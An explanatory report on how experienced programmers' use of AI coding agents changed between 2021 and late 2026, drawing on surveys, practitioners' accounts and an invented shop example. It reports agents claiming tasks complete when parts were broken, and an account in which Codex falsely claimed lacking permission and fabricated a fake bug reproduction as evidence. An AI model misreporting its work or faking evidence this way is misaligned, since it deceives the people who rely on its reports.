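# How experienced programmers' reliance on AI coding assistants has changed, and what they still correct

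## What coding assistants do and what correcting them involves

An AI coding assistant is any tool that uses a large language model to help write or change code. A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text that can plausibly continue a given text, including code. When these tools first became widely available in 2021, they suggested the next few lines of code. By late 2026, programmers also give them whole tasks, such as fixing a reported bug or adding a feature, and look at the result afterwards. Experienced programmers have corrected the tools throughout, but the errors that take up their time have changed as the tools have changed.

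### How a change becomes part of a program

Production code is the code that real users depend on, such as the version of a shop's website that takes orders, rather than a prototype. Programmers on a team usually edit a copy of it and run the project's tests, which are small programs that call parts of the code with known inputs and check the results. Many languages also have a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. The programmer then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the changes to the project. In code review, colleagues read the diff (the list of lines added and removed), comment on it, and approve it or turn it down. Code review depends on the reviewer's time and knowledge, and tests depend on somebody having thought of the right thing to test.

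### Completion, chat and agents

In mid-2025, *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants* (Lau and Guo, 2025) classified 58 commercial products and 32 academic prototypes. Lau and Guo found that both groups had moved from line completion (2021–2022) to chat (2023–2024) and then toward agents (2024–2025). The major products now offer all three.

Line-completion tools show a suggestion in grey text at the cursor as the programmer types, and pressing Tab accepts it. GitHub's original Copilot sent the model only the lines around the cursor, partly because models of that period could take in only roughly 4,000 words at a time. Programmers correct these tools by typing past a suggestion or fixing a line they have just accepted.

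In a chat, the programmer describes what the code should do, copies the answer into the project, runs it, and pastes any error message back. In *My AI Adoption Journey*, Hashimoto (2026), the creator of the terminal program Ghostty, found that for existing projects this was far less efficient than writing the code by hand.

A coding agent reads files, edits code and runs commands itself, in a loop, until it judges the task done. Hashimoto says an agent must at least be able to read files, execute programs and make web requests.

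The main dates run as follows.

- **2019:** Tabnine, the earliest such tool that Lau and Guo found, used the model GPT-2 to complete fragments of code.
- **June 2021:** GitHub, the code-hosting company, opened a technical preview of Copilot. GitHub (2021) described it as suggesting "whole lines or entire functions".
- **November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT, and chat became the usual way to ask a model for code.
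- **February to April 2025:** GitHub announced an agent mode for Copilot, which runs commands on the programmer's own machine, and OpenAI launched its agent Codex CLI.
- **May 2025:** Copilot gained an agent that works in the background on GitHub's servers. As GitHub (2025) explained, a programmer assigns it an issue (a written report of a fault or a wish), it runs the project's tests, and it then asks for review. Programmers can request changes by commenting on the pull request, as they would with a colleague.
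- **August 2025:** Lau and Guo noted a new group of tools for running many copies of an agent in parallel.
- **November 2026:** GitHub (2026) described an experimental inbox that gathers agent sessions from all of a programmer's projects and puts those needing attention first. Programmers could also schedule automated work to the minute, and the newly added models were Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon.

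Programmers took up agents quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Well-known programmers such as Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, have described switching to agents in their own work.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It also keeps nothing between one call and the next, as the programmer Simon Willison explains in a guide for newcomers, *How coding agents work*, so other software has to send it the whole conversation every time. That software is part of the harness: the instructions, tools and automatic checks that surround a model when it works as an agent. An OpenAI engineer, Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the cycle for Codex:

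1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, any rules the project supplies, and the programmer's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command that lists files.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the harness runs it and adds the output to the end of the prompt.
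4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats.
5. When the model returns a message with no tool request in it, the loop stops and control goes back to the programmer.

*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, gives the example of asking the agent to fix failing tests. The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

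The agent's loop ends when the model writes a closing message, and the basic loop has no step that checks this message against the state of the code. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the programmer gets back something the agent "believes works" and then has to check it. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 agent users in August and September 2026, and 41% said they often had agents report work as complete when parts were missing or broken.

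Agents can also stop following instructions during long tasks. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle in one call, and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it hands back control. As the window fills, the harness replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation can get lost this way. For example, an agent told to "use our existing functions" may later stop doing so. Anthropic advises programmers to put lasting rules in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session.

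While Claude Code works, people can stop it with a key press or type a correction. They can also restore earlier versions of the files, but this does not undo changes a command has already made to a remote database. In manual mode, the agent needs approval before each edit and command. In automatic mode, a separate program called a classifier sorts actions by risk, reviewing most of them and blocking the dangerous ones. Teaching slides from UT Austin treat approving a plan and accepting the result as separate decisions, and warn that people skip the later check because they liked the plan.

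Some corrections carry over to later tasks. Hashimoto uses the term "harness engineering" for adding a line to the project's rule file, or a new automatic check, after each mistake so that the agent does not repeat it.

### One small change and its faults

In an invented example, the owner of a shop that sells through a single website wants customers with ten earlier orders to get 5% off. A programmer gives the job to an agent. The shop's code has a pricing module, which works out what an order costs, and a separate file that draws the checkout page.

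The agent's first draft calls `countPastOrders`, a function that does not exist in the project. The model generated a plausible name for one. This is a hallucination, meaning output that refers to something that does not exist or did not happen. It would also be a hallucination if the agent's closing message said that tests had passed when the agent had run none.

The agent's next draft charges customers the right amount. Five percent off €19.99 leaves €18.9905, so the agent has written an eleven-line function that rounds a price to the nearest cent. The project already has a function for that, `toCents`, which every other file uses. The duplicate is a style fault, meaning working code that breaks a project's conventions or is needlessly long, repetitive or hard to read. If the shop begins to sell in yen, which has no cents, and somebody updates `toCents` without knowing about the duplicate,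 the duplicate will still round prices to two decimal places.

The programmer points this out and the agent removes the duplicate. But the discount rule is in the file that draws the checkout page. Every total is correct as long as customers can buy only through the website. Then the shop launches a phone app that gets its totals from the pricing module, and regular customers don't get their discount in the app. This is a design fault, meaning that the code works but its structure makes the system harder to extend, understand or keep reliable. Moving one rule takes little work. If the shop found prices computed in a dozen places and decided to redraw the boundaries between pricing, checkout and invoicing, it would be re-architecting, which means changing how the main parts of a system are divided and connected.

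| Fault | Compiler | Tests | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a function that does not exist | Rejects it in a language such as Java; Python does not check such names before running | Fail, if any test runs that line | Notices it after looking up the name |
| Second rounding function | Accepts it | Pass | Notices it if they know about `toCents` |
| Discount rule in the checkout file | Accepts it | Pass, unless someone wrote a test for discounts in the pricing module | Notices it if they know where the project keeps its prices |

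The loop changes which of these faults a programmer sees. A compiler error goes back into the prompt as tool output, so the agent can often repair the invented function before anyone looks. The duplicate and the misplaced rule produce no such signal unless the team has added a check, such as a program that searches for near-identical functions. In a project with good automatic checks, agents would therefore probably leave programmers fewer hallucinated names and relatively more faults of style and design. A project with few tests benefits much less.

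These groups overlap somewhat. The second rounding function is only repetition when the agent writes it, but it is a maintenance problem a year later. Plain bugs, such as a discount that starts at nine orders instead of ten, belong to none of these groups, and tests exist mainly to catch them.

### Counting reliance and counting correction

Reliance is how much work a programmer hands to an assistant. Researchers measure it in several ways, which may give different results. The share of code is the fraction of new lines that an assistant wrote. It rises when the assistant writes more code than necessary, as with the eleven unnecessary lines in the shop's code. Frequency of use does not distinguish one question a day from a full day of delegation. Autonomy is how much an agent may do without asking, and researchers measure it from either surveys or the permission settings people use. Those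 settings partly reflect the vendor's defaults. In current versions of Claude Code, automatic mode is the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, so a count of automatic approvals from late 2026 includes people who never changed the setting.

The last measure is willingness to work without AI. This is hard to study because an experiment that asks people to work without their assistant tends to lose those who rely on it most. The result is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out.

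Correction is anything a programmer does to fix an assistant's work, and the usual measures count it at different stages. Programmers interrupt the assistant while it is working, tend to edit its code within minutes or hours, and reject changes at code review. They may also delete code weeks later. Researchers call it rework when someone deletes or rewrites code soon after it was written. Any of these actions can also occur when the assistant has made no mistake. A programmer may interrupt after a change of mind, or a team may delete the code for a discount because the shop has dropped the offer. A low count doesn't prove that the code is good either, because code that nobody has read also goes uncorrected.

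Programmers can rely more on an assistant even as they make more corrections to its work. Suppose a programmer hands over ten tasks a week and has to fix four of them, and a year later hands over forty and fixes eight. The number of corrections has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 40% to 20%. The tasks may also have become harder, which would push the rate back up even if the tool had improved.

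Programmers who approve every step can redirect the agent each time it asks for permission, so they need to interrupt it less. Once approval is automatic, interrupting is the main way left to steer it. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often and also interrupted more often. A rise in interruptions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that programmers trust the tool less, and it has to be compared with how much work they handed over.

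### What "experienced" can mean

"Experienced" in those records means having spent time with the tool. Elsewhere it may mean having years of programming practice or knowing a particular codebase, and a person can have any one of these without the others. A programmer with twenty years of practice who joined the invented shop last week would probably suspect that a price rule does not belong in a file that draws a page, but would not know about `toCents`. The junior colleague who wrote `toCents` would spot the duplicate at once. Both might be unaware that a long session can lose its early instructions.

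Hashimoto's account shows that skill with a coding assistant can be separate from programming skill. Hashimoto was already an accomplished programmer but got poor results from Claude Code at first, and learned to use it by doing the same work twice, once by hand and once by pushing an agent to an equally good result. The lessons were to split work into small, clear tasks, plan vague requests in a separate session, and give the agent a way to check its work. Hashimoto reports having to revisit these lessons constantly as models change.

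Wu and colleagues asked about programming experience and agent use separately. Their respondents had used agents for a median of 12 months, and the largest group, 27.6%, had programmed for three to five years. If experience is measured by time with the tool, a student who has run Claude Code every day for a year counts as more experienced than a veteran engineer in the first week of using it.

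## What experienced programmers report about their own practice

Four well-known programmers have described their use of coding assistants in enough detail to show how it changed between 2025 and late 2026. Mitchell Hashimoto created Ghostty, Simon Willison co-created the web framework Django in 2003, and Andrej Karpathy has programmed for about two decades. Dan Luu started out at Centaur, a processor design company, and worked there for ten years until 2013. All four had programmed for years, but in early 2025 they were as new to coding agents as anyone else.

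### The change in late 2025

In the summer of 2025, even programmers who liked coding assistants tended to supervise them closely. That July, Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the database Redis, had models review code, build prototypes and write parts of programs to exact specifications. He avoided the agents built into code editors, because they hide which text the model receives, and instead pasted the relevant code into a chat page. Models left alone with a difficult goal tended to write fragile, complicated and unnecessarily large programs. Willison quoted Sanfilippo's advice at the time and also preferred pasting.

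Andrej Karpathy told an interviewer in October 2025 that agents "just don't work", but he had changed his mind by January. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, agents did about 20% of his coding in November and about 80% in December. These are his own estimates, and they could refer to time, tasks or lines of code. The main benefit was that he could take on more, including projects that had not been worth the effort before and code he had not known how to write. He also said he was slowly losing the ability to write code by hand.

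In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) dates the change to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Until then, Willison had not used Claude Code every day because correcting it took up too much of the time it saved. Opus 4.5 was the first model in Claude Code whose output was generally right the first time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, released the same month, made Codex similarly reliable. Luu began using agents for data analysis at about the same time, and some analyses took hours instead of weeks.

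### How Hashimoto learned what to delegate

Hashimoto's change took longer. The first success came in a chat page, when Hashimoto gave Gemini a screenshot of the command palette (a searchable list of commands) in the editor Zed and asked for a copy written for the Mac. Ghostty's Mac version still uses that code with light changes. Chat did worse on other requests, so Hashimoto moved to Claude Code, where at first every result needed touching up.

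After a period of doing every task twice, Hashimoto was as fast with agents as by hand, but no faster, because he spent most of the time watching them. He also learned from the exercise which tasks not to give an agent.

Hashimoto then began running agents in the last half hour of the working day, when Hashimoto was tired anyway. The agents surveyed software libraries, tried out vague ideas that Hashimoto never expected to release, and sorted through new bug reports and pull requests, but they were not allowed to reply to anybody. In the morning Hashimoto read their reports, picked out the problems that an agent would almost certainly solve, and had an agent work on those in the background, one at a time, while writing other code by hand. Hashimoto kept desktop notifications off so that the agent could not interrupt.

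By this stage Hashimoto relied on agents enough not to want to go back to working without them, but handed over only a modest amount of work. In February 2026 an agent was running for 10% to 20% of a normal working day, and Hashimoto never ran more than one at once. The rate of correction was low partly because Hashimoto deliberately chose background tasks that were easy to get right.

### Turning mistakes into permanent checks

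Once agents were doing regular work, Hashimoto turned to harness engineering, which aims to keep agents from making the same mistake twice. For simple mistakes, such as running the wrong command, Hashimoto adds a line to the rule file, AGENTS.md. Every line in Ghostty's file came from an agent's mistake, and Hashimoto reports that the file stopped almost all of those mistakes. For other mistakes, Hashimoto writes a small program that lets the agent detect its error, such as one that takes a screenshot of the running application or runs only the relevant tests.

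Willison mostly uses tests for the same purpose. In *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit*, Willison (2026) describes starting every session by telling the agent how to run the project's tests, and then to write a failing test before the code that makes the test pass. He had always found this method too tedious to follow by hand. He also has the agent start the web server and send it real requests, which often turns up bugs the tests missed.

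Programmers can prevent style faults in a similar way. Agents copy the patterns they find in a project, so Willison starts most new projects from a template with one or two tests in the preferred style. In the invented shop, a programmer would make sure every existing file used `toCents` before an agent added another file.

A line in a rule file is weaker than a programmed check, because the model can fail to follow it. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu estimates that with a handful of agents running, one of them would break a written instruction a few times a day. Luu then added a line telling agents to re-read the rules whenever the harness had summarised the conversation, and the failures fell to one every week or two. Luu is not sure that the line was the cause.

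The later rate is roughly one failure per rule for every hundred days an agent works. Ten agents with ten rules each would break about one rule a day, and a person reviewing their work would usually notice. A thousand agents with the same rules would break about a hundred a day. Hashimoto ran one agent at a time, so a rule file that nearly solved the problem for Ghostty could still fail badly in a company that runs hundreds of agents. At that scale, a team would need programmed checks for any rule that matters.

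### Reading less of the code

Willison's posts show one programmer gradually giving up reading code line by line. On 11 October, Willison (2025) suspected that a key skill in working with agents was an intuition for when not to read every line closely, and added, "This feels deeply uncomfortable!"

By February 2026 the discomfort had eased a little. At the Pragmatic Summit, Willison compared an agent to another team in a large company. Programmers read the documentation for that team's service and look at its code only if something breaks. Willison trusted Opus 4.5 with kinds of problem it had already handled well, such as fetching records from a database and returning them a page at a time. The AI team at StrongDM, a security company, had gone further and decided that nobody would write or read code. Willison called that "wildly irresponsible" but wanted to know how it could be working.

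In May, Willison had stopped reviewing simple code of this kind and felt guilty about using it in production, according to *PR review when everyone has LLMs*, a blog post from September 2026. By 22 August, Willison had come to think that a programmer has to be able to give an agent clear instructions and then confirm that it has carried them out correctly. Sometimes that means reading every line, but Willison now argued that reading had never been the most effective way to check a change.

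In the 24 November post, Willison writes that Claude Fable 5.2 has almost exactly the same taste as Willison and can build any software that a person can imagine and clearly describe. In three weeks Willison had released three new versions of Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data, and five of the command-line program LLM. Willison does not expect to go back to typing most code by hand.

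Other programmers revised their advice that autumn. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) withdraws advice from two years earlier to review every generated line. Osmani now thinks every change needs some review and a person responsible for the decision to release it, but agents can do much of the reading. *PR review when everyone has LLMs* (2026) describes a programmer who trusts GPT-5.6 Sol's code more than their own for large parts of their work, when the task is well specified. The model's code is about as neat as the programmer's, and the model finds many more edge cases.

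### Whether testing can replace review

If people read less of the code, something else has to find the faults. Luu thinks heavy testing can do this better than people can, and is fairly comfortable with releasing large amounts of code that nobody has reviewed.

This confidence comes from Centaur, where about 20 designers and 20 test engineers shared roughly a thousand machines that generated and ran tests around the clock. The company did not review code by default and wrote almost no tests by hand. A group of employees once read all of the code as an experiment and, as Luu remembers it, found fewer than ten bugs. Luu believes even an exceptionally good reviewer finds far fewer bugs per hour than an average Centaur test engineer did.

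Centaur relied on randomized testing, in which a program generates the inputs and checks that certain conditions hold for all of them. An ordinary test of the invented shop might check that a regular customer pays €18.99 for a €19.99 item. A randomized test would generate thousands of customers and baskets, send each order through the website and the phone app, and check that the two totals agree. It would catch the missing discount in the app without anybody reading the code, but only once the app existed. Before that, no test of totals would reveal that the discount rule is in the wrong file.

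Several programmers have tried Luu's approach with agents. One sceptic had Claude write randomized tests and found several classes of bugs worth fixing. Two others, Dennis Snell and Jon Surrell, found bugs in their own code, in the three biggest web browsers and in the HTML specification. Luu reports that asking an agent to "test" or "test more" does not find the same bugs. An agent's default tests are therefore weak, and the programmer has to tell it what kind of testing to do.

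An agent can also produce a test that proves nothing. In 2025 Luu asked Codex to find which code change had introduced a user interface bug, and gave it a range of dates to search. Codex first named a change from outside that range, followed by one or two others that were obviously wrong. It then named a plausible one and said it had written a test confirming it. When Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment, Codex falsely claimed it lacked permission and offered a video from a simulated browser instead. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it.

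Luu still had doubts and tried both versions by hand. The bug was not there. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that produced a fake failure. This hallucination was much harder to spot than an invented function name because it came with evidence. The next change Codex named was the right one, and Luu judged that the exercise had still saved a lot of time.

The episode counts against replacing review with testing when the same agent writes the code, the test and the report. Willison once avoided this problem when adding file uploads to Datasette. He had Claude first write tests that several existing web frameworks passed, then write the new code to pass the same tests. The frameworks provided a standard of correct behaviour that did not depend on the new code.

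Accidentally in Code's *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (2026) reports that a team of two, working mainly by automated checking, went from 31 merged pull requests in April 2026 to 931 in November. They made eight urgent fixes to the live product in August, seven of them for defects, and four in November, one of them for a defect. Urgent defects therefore did not rise with output, though this count leaves out faults that do not yet hurt a customer. The pair spent more on running their checks than on AI. They had built their system this way from the start, and they warn that adding such checks to an existing one is much harder.

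The team that makes Claude Code has also reduced how much code people read. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the team's search for the least human review time that does not increase incidents or reverts (changes that somebody has to undo). Claude reviews and fixes most changes at least once before anyone asks a person to look. The team is describing its own product, and tracking incidents and reverts would not reveal the misplaced discount rule while the shop had only a website.

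Some objections concern what review does besides finding bugs. Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, argued in July 2026 that much of a team's common understanding of its software came from having to read each other's code and ask questions about it. Ronacher accepts that this was slow and that much of the slowness was waste, but says it was also how people found out whether they still agreed about how the system worked. In *Make the change easy, then make the easy change* (2026), Dudycz reports never having liked pull requests much but always having defended the review part, on the principle that people should understand what a practice is for before they abolish it.

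Review did not always do these jobs well. Beck, in *party of one for code review*, recalls colleagues approving changes that perhaps nobody had read, and structural problems that emerged only after the team had built three more features on top of them. Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, suggests that companies were already using review to solve the wrong problems before AI.

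Mario Zechner, who created the agent framework Pi, argued in March 2026 for slowing down. A person can write only so much bad code in a day, but a group of agents has no such limit, so small mistakes pile up faster than anyone can deal with them. Programmers who have stopped reading the code do not notice until it has become very hard to work with. Willison fully agreed, and warned that a program can easily change until its programmers can no longer reason about it. The November post, with its eight releases in three weeks, does not return to this worry. SQLite's developers went further than Zechner and refused all agent-written code, though they accept agents' bug reports that include a reproducible test.

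Luu's argument about finding bugs is probably the stronger one, at least for teams that have the resources for thorough tests and can base them on something other than the agent's own description of its work. None of these accounts includes evidence that testing keeps a program well structured or a team's understanding of it up to date.

### What stopped needing correction and what did not

| Account | Tools | Code | Corrected less | Still corrected |
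|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashimoto, February 2026 | Claude Code, GPT-5.2-Codex | Ghostty, Hashimoto's own project | Wrong commands and other mistakes covered by a written rule | New mistakes as they appear |
| Karpathy in The Decoder, January 2026 | Claude and Codex | Not named | Syntax errors | Wrong assumptions, bloated code, unused code left in place |
| Luu, 2026 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, Claude up to Fable 5 | An employer's product and personal projects | Broken instructions | False explanations, data analysis, choice of approach |
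| Willison, November 2026 | Claude Code, from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2 | Datasette, LLM, small tools and games | Routine mistakes in everyday code | Dull games, until asked to improve them |

The first errors to disappear were mostly ones a machine can detect. In August 2024 Luu described a simple loop that ran a model's code and kept prompting the model until the tests passed. All the major tools now do this themselves. Invented function names hardly come up in the later accounts, probably because the tools now catch them this way.

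Most of the errors Karpathy listed in January 2026 produce no such signal. The models made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking. They did not ask for clarification, point out contradictions or object to bad requests. They also wrote a thousand lines where a hundred would do, then shortened the code as soon as he asked. Karpathy compared these errors to those of a hasty junior developer and advised anyone whose code mattered to watch the models "like a hawk".

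Undated posts by other programmers give examples of the same faults. Goedecke describes constantly having to push agents towards simpler designs. For some short tasks that could run in parallel, an agent proposed a system of background jobs when an ordinary request from the web page would have been enough. davep found that an agent had written separate functions to count words and estimate reading time, and had copied the same text-cleaning steps into both. The agent had noted in a comment that the two functions followed the same rules, but had not moved the shared steps into one place.

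An agent can usually repair faults like these once somebody points them out. In February, Willison argued that bad code from an agent is therefore a choice. A programmer who asks for a better structure can get cleaner code than they would have written by hand, because an agent will do an hour of tidying that a person would skip. But the programmer still has to notice the problem. One of the games Willison made in the autumn was boring until he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make it "a LOT more fun", after which the model spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing it.

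Luu describes errors that are harder to fix by pointing them out. Luu started building a program to play the board game Azul without knowing anything about such programs, and let the agent suggest methods. With GPT-5.1 and 5.2, every direction the agent proposed was bad. Luu repeated the experiment months later with GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and they failed in the same ways. Fable 5 did better in that it could continue usefully on its own after 15 to 20 corrections.

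Some of Luu's own corrections to the Azul program required finding a cause that the agent had missed. The program nearly always opened the game in the second column of the board. Lowering the value it gave to that column would only have hidden the problem, so Luu had it practise on games in which the columns swapped places partway through. It learned that a nearly full column is worth finishing wherever it is, and its play improved overall. When another programmer told Claude to stop a similar program from making one terrible move, Claude did so, but the program kept making other bad moves that had the same cause.

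Agents did worse at data analysis. Every analysis Luu had seen from them was wrong, including one by Opus 4.8 in which a single task used 514% of the available resources. Luu also finds that agents explain bugs wrongly about half the time unless they have to check the explanation by running code. Published benchmarks of this tendency do not match Luu's experience. Luu still relies heavily on agents for analysis. In one case, Luu let an agent keep producing results that were certain to be wrong and corrected only the parts that mattered. This took about five minutes of Luu's time over a few days, compared with an estimated one to three hours for closer supervision and perhaps two days without AI.

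Luu and Willison disagree less than they seem to. Willison mostly asks for web software, which is common in models' training data, and he can tell at a glance whether the result is right. Luu's difficult cases are tasks for which nobody has written down what a good answer looks like. Fable 5.2, the model that impressed Willison in November, is also newer than any Luu describes testing.

### How far the accounts can be trusted

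These programmers chose to write about agents, and most of them found agents useful, so they are not a representative sample of their profession. People who gave up after a bad week had less reason to write about it. Some of these programmers also have a financial interest in the subject. Osmani co-wrote the Claude Code team's account of its own product, while Hashimoto says he does not work for, invest in or advise any AI company.

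Most of them were also working on code they knew unusually well. Hashimoto created Ghostty and Willison created Datasette, so each would notice at once if a function was in the wrong place. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, notes that a solo developer with no users has different problems from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. On the team, the person who gives an agent a task may not know why the old code was written as it was, and the person who does know may not see the result until review.

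Programmers who receive agent-written code from others are less positive. In October 2025 the programmer Simon Højberg described reviewers having to point out new functions that nothing called, libraries that did not exist and code that did not compile. Agents could already run code by then, so the people submitting it had probably not asked them to, or had used a chat page. In the interview *Mitchell Hashimoto's new way of writing code* (February 2026), Hashimoto complains that AI has made it trivial to send open-source projects contributions that look plausible but are wrong. A programmer can therefore be happy using agents and still object to the agent-written code that other people submit.

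The dates programmers give are not always reliable. Luu places the fake bug reproduction in the middle of 2025 and thinks the model was GPT-5.0 or 5.1, but GPT-5.1 did not come out until November. In February 2026 Willison recalled that agents had begun to write more than half of the code about six months earlier, and in November recalled not using Claude Code daily until Opus 4.5. Both can be true if Willison was using a different agent in between. Short notes written at the time, like Willison's from October 2025, are better evidence of what a programmer thought than a later summary. Impressions of speed are even weaker evidence, because a programmer can feel faster without finishing sooner.

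A single programmer also can't easily tell whether a new model or habit has made a difference. Luu tested a popular instruction that makes a model write in clipped phrases to save money. On one coding task with GPT-5.5, the average cost after two runs was $12.45 with the instruction and $40.38 without it, but after fifty runs it was $17.97 and $24.21. Code quality varied so much between runs that, on every task, the best combination of model and settings sometimes did worse than the worst combination. A programmer who tries a new model on three tasks and no longer sees an old fault may just have been lucky.

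## What surveys and observation show about delegation

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. These figures include people who used any AI tool, however rarely.

### How many programmers use agents

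Stack Overflow also asked about agents in 2025, and again in late April 2026 in a short survey that 1,100 people answered. Its *Agents on a leash* (2026) gives both sets of answers.

| Answer | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses agents at work daily | 14% | 37% |
| Uses them weekly | 9% | 13% |
| Uses them monthly or less | 8% | 9% |
| Does not, but plans to | 17% | 4% |
| Uses only AI that is not autonomous | 37% | 16% |
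| Uses no AI | 14% | 21% |

Agent use rose 28 points, from 31% to 59%, and daily users account for 23 of those points. In a random sample of 1,100 people, the margin of error on the 59% would be about three points either way, so chance cannot explain a rise this large.

A different mix of respondents could explain part of the growth in agent use. The share who used no AI also rose, from 14% to 21%, which a move from chat to agents would not cause. Either a fair number of people gave up AI in under a year, or the April survey reached a different group. The second seems more likely, since AI use had risen in every annual survey. The true growth in agent use could therefore be somewhat larger or smaller than 28 points.

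In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% of respondents rarely or never let an agent run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval. About two-thirds used a single agent. Of those who ran several specialised agents, 85% used them daily, compared with 54% of people with one agent.

Software architects, who tend to be senior, were more likely than full-stack developers to use agents daily (52% against 40%) and worried more about accuracy. This would fit the idea that experienced people rely on agents more and also expect more from them. But the architects' percentages are exactly what 27 respondents would produce, and the gap in daily use would disappear if three of them had answered differently.

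Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% of AI users in the full survey, which drew 30,903 responses, used coding agents. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 31% and 59%, which are shares of everyone who answered. If four in five respondents used AI, 66% of them would be about 53% of all respondents, which is lower than the April figure of 59%.

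The figures for daily use have the same problem. In 2025, 47.1% of all respondents used AI tools daily, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). In 2026, 73% of those who used coding assistants or agents did so daily. Among the 79% of 2025 respondents who used any AI, about 60% used it daily, which cuts the apparent rise in half. Even then, the comparison is between users of any AI tool in 2025 and users of coding tools in 2026.

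Stack Overflow also changed its main question in 2026, from asking about AI tools "in your development process" to asking about AI tools or agents "in your role at work", according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). A programmer who used a chatbot only to write emails could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Stack Overflow no longer asks people whether they are developers by profession, so Our World in Data now treats people as professional developers if they create code as a primary part of their job.

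None of these samples is random, because people choose to take part and Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. JetBrains, which makes code editors, tried to correct for this in its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), which covers 24,534 developers who answered between April and June 2025. It weighted their answers by country, employment, programming language and use of JetBrains products. If the survey reached too few developers in India, for example, each Indian answer would count for more. Weighting cannot correct for an unmeasured trait, such as interest in AI, and JetBrains acknowledges that its own customers may still have been more likely to respond.

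In a single survey, 67% of people who developed with AI in 2026 used it to generate code in areas they knew and 61% used it for debugging, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot production systems. Programmers therefore delegated most where they could judge the result themselves and a mistake would not immediately reach a customer.

### Trust under two different questions

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, including 3% who trusted it highly. The most common frustration, which 66% chose, was answers that were almost right. These take longer to correct than obviously wrong answers because the programmer first has to find the error.

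A year later, Stack Overflow (2026) reported that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, up from 31%. Most of this increase probably comes from the new answer options. The largest group in 2026, 48%, chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". A programmer who checks everything because the tool is often wrong could have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and this answer in 2026 without changing their mind. The 87% also includes the 16% who trusted AI only for low-risk tasks.

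Only 6.6% trusted AI for many tasks, including important decisions, and 12.3% did not trust it for most work. The baseline is uncertain because Stack Overflow has published 29%, 31% and 33% as the share who trusted AI in 2025.

The April survey offers a better comparison, although its sample was different. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents fell from 57% to 47%, and the share who strongly agreed that security was a barrier fell from 56% to 44%. Concern about cost also fell, from 53% to 38%. Agent use nearly doubled, while worry about accuracy fell by about a sixth. Many programmers evidently started or kept using agents while still worrying about mistakes.

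### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers about what they gained from AI. Only 87 were software engineers, and most of the others were academics, researchers, founders or managers. On average, the respondents had programmed for 12 years but had used coding agents for seven months.

The median respondent to METR's survey reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents three questions about how much more valuable their work had become, defining value as whatever they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

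The two measures can differ a lot even when everybody answers honestly. Suppose a programmer at the invented shop uses an agent to repair the checkout in three days instead of five, and to build a sales dashboard in two days instead of ten. All of this would have taken 15 days by hand instead of five, so the programmer is three times as fast. But without AI, the programmer would have spent the week on the checkout, and nobody would have built the dashboard. If the owner thinks the dashboard is worth a fifth as much as the repair, the week's work is worth only 1.2 times what it would have been without AI.

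METR had expected such a gap because people take on extra tasks once AI makes them easy, as Karpathy does. Value is therefore the better measure for a team that wants to know whether it needs fewer programmers, but it is harder to estimate.

In one of the value questions, METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. In another, it asked what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. METR designed the second answer to be roughly the inverse of the first, so a person who answered two months would also answer a half. The two sets of answers were meaningfully inconsistent, which suggests that respondents had no settled estimate.

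Respondents also put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. They gave all three figures in one sitting, so the apparent trend does not come from repeated surveys. They estimated the 2025 figure from memory and may not have made any such estimate at the time.

METR gives several reasons for doubting the size of the gains. Its own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group, perhaps because they knew that participants in METR's early-2025 experiment had overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. They may also do different work. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people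 METR emailed responded, and it paid around 70% of participants.

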